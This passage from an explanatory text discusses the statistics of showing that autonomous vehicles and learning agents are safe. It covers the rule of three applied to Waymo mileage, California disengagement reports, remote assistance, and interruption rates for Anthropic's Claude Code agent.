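Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. They treated each mile as a trial and took the 2013 US death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the benchmark. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. They calculated that 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

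Fleets have since grown. Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its 3,000 robotaxis were driving over four million miles a week. The table applies the rule to three human benchmarks from Kalra and Paddock.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 test cars | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years | 69 weeks |
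| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days | 7 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days | 3 days |

These are minimums, because no large fleet will avoid every crash. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%. Even at four million miles a week, that would take 42 years.

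By June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the car, about the distance in the 2016 calculation. The company still publishes no separate result for deaths because it considers the mileage too low for statistical significance. The evidence is strong for more frequent harms. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers on comparable streets.

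Waymo's cars drove all those miles after the safety drivers had left, so the miles can't have been the reason for removing the drivers. Waymo bases that decision on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that a car is safe enough to drive without a human.

California also asks for a safety case, along with test mileage. Under the rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary-sized vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before its maker can apply for commercial use. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash show only that the crash rate is below about 6,000 per 100 million miles, some 30 times the human rate of reported crashes. Most of the evidence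 that a system is safe therefore has to come from the safety case, although the test mileage can reveal a bad system.

### When the learner changes

The rule of three assumes a constant failure rate, but a learning agent changes. If the warehouse robot updates its policy every night, its 400 clean lifts in a day are strictly evidence only about that day's policy. The count restarts each morning, so one day's lifts can never show that the failure rate is below one in 133. It would be reckless to assume that each new policy is at least as safe as the last. The Pong agent, for example, still went through periods when it was likely to attempt a catastrophe after it had mastered the game.

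The simplest remedy is to stop the learning before the test begins. But if the robot then fails and engineers correct the fault, strictly speaking they have a new robot that has not been tested.

A large fleet has the same problem. If Waymo changed its software every week and counted only the miles since the last change, four million miles without an event would give an upper limit of 75 events per 100 million miles. That is about the human rate of reported injuries and nearly 70 times the human death rate. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would leave too little data for firm conclusions. It also evaluates each new release separately before using it. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the constant changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from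 the older miles.

Discarding all earlier evidence is too strict if a change is small. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor agrees that assuming no change is normally wrong, but still finds it useful to calculate what the evidence would show under that assumption, because some safety claims fail even then. The contributor also asks how much evidence from driving can add to what engineers could claim beforehand.

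Suppose the warehouse engineers are 90% sure that an update introduced no new fault, and that any fault would cause one failure in 10,000 trips. By Bayes' rule, they need about 47,000 clean trips to become 99.9% sure. If tests before the update had already made them 99% sure, they would need about 23,000. The earlier evidence halves the number of trips, but the engineers still need to run them and have to justify the 99%.

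A change of surroundings can matter as much as a change of software. Waymo's published safety comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. Sataua reports that incidents in construction zones led to a restriction and corrective measures in May 2026, and that service gradually resumed from late July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Six days later, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", also citing a car that had tried to get around police vehicles slowing the traffic. At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers,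 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### Near misses, staged dangers and simulation

Waymo told Sataua that the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of collisions would have missed them. Near misses can reveal a problem much sooner than collisions because they are more common. If one near miss in 1,000 ends in a collision, a tester could show that collisions occur on fewer than one trip in ten million by watching 30,000 trips without a near miss, instead of 30 million without a collision. The shortcut fails if the ratio changes. For example, a robot that brakes less readily may have fewer abrupt stops and more collisions.

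California's new rules require companies to report one such warning sign, hard braking. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.

Testers can also look for failures on purpose. Suppose someone steps out from behind a pallet on one trip in 10,000. If testers stage this 3,000 times with dummies and the robot always stops, it fails in at most about one encounter in 1,000, which is one trip in ten million. Showing the same through ordinary operation would take 30 million trips, or about 205 years at 400 trips a day. But the calculation requires knowing how often people step out, and the dummies have to behave like people. The tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

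Simulation makes dangerous situations easier to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each human driver. The software avoided all the simulated crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. No fleet could encounter so many deadly situations on the road in a reasonable time. But the test consists of situations in which people failed, and a machine may fail where people rarely do, such as at a closed lane.

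### Takeovers by safety drivers

California has the best-known official record of interventions in self-driving cars. A disengagement, in the state's terms, occurs when a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026) covers test miles on public roads from December 2024 through November 2025. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog compiled figures for three companies from this record in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

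| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The DMV warns that it didn't design the reports for comparing companies. There are good reasons not to conclude from them that Zoox's cars need a third as much help as Waymo's and about a hundredth as much as Nuro's.

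The companies report their own disengagements and, as The Robot Report pointed out about an earlier year, each decides what counts as one. Suppose two companies run identical cars that get into danger once every 50,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over only when they see danger, and the other tells them to take over at every construction site, about once every 500 miles. The second company will report roughly 100 times as many disengagements per mile, although its drivers may well be safer.

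Some routes are also riskier than others. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the streets it serves in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a company could more than triple its apparent safety by moving from San Francisco to Phoenix. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, but the totals aren't enough to tell whether its cars got worse, its routes got harder or its drivers became more cautious.

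The record also omits most of the relevant driving, including simulation, private roads, tests in other states and all service under a commercial permit. Waymo's test miles for the entire year are fewer than its fleet was driving in a single week by February 2026. Driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision are also excluded. According to CBT News, Tesla has reported no autonomous test miles in California since 2019, so its lack of recent disengagements is not evidence of perfect driving.

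California is now abandoning the measure. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV explains that disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies will instead report takeovers prompted by a malfunction or degradation of the driving system. This removes much of the effect of driver caution, but may also leave out cases where a driver corrected a bad decision by a system with no evident malfunction.

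Crash rates would be a better basis for comparison if every company published its mileage. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

### Help from a distance

A car without a safety driver may still have an overseer in an office. Waymo's remote staff answer questions from its cars but don't watch any of them continuously, and the cars can reject their advice. About 70 staff were on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars.

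Waymo doesn't say how many queries its staff answer. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff worked 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week. Even if they were never idle, they could have spent an average of at most about 106 seconds per ride. The true average could be far lower, and some of the 70 handle emergencies and the aftermath of collisions.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Its 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, shows that such a count would mix different kinds of help. Most remote staff only give advice, but Tesla's can also take over and drive at up to 10 miles per hour. A count of queries would also record a remote assistant's mistakes as help. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying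 on wrong information from a remote assistant.

None of these figures measures how much help a car needs in order to learn. Developers study takeovers afterwards and use them to improve their software, as Kalra and Paddock describe, but the disengagement record doesn't show which takeovers led to changes. Waymo describes remote assistance as advice for the situation at hand, not as training.

### Interruptions of software agents

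Similar records now exist for agents that write software. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study that includes usage figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (rounds of the conversation), and experienced users in about 9%.

The increase in interruptions doesn't mean that the agent did worse for experienced users. By default, Claude Code asks permission for each action, so new users can refuse a bad command before it runs and have less reason to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Because experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, they have more to stop once the agent is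 running. They may also set harder tasks.

On the most complex tasks, the agent also asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to figures from the study quoted by the software company Cosmic. Counting only interruptions would therefore miss most of the help on those tasks.

People in these sessions were using Claude Code, not training it, and the study doesn't describe the agent learning from the interruptions. The percentages therefore can't show how many corrections such an agent needs to learn a task, or that people could safely stop watching. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people who keep seeing permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. If a user approves 3,000 commands without reading them, those approvals don't count as 3,000 trials without a failure, because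 nobody checked whether any of the commands failed.
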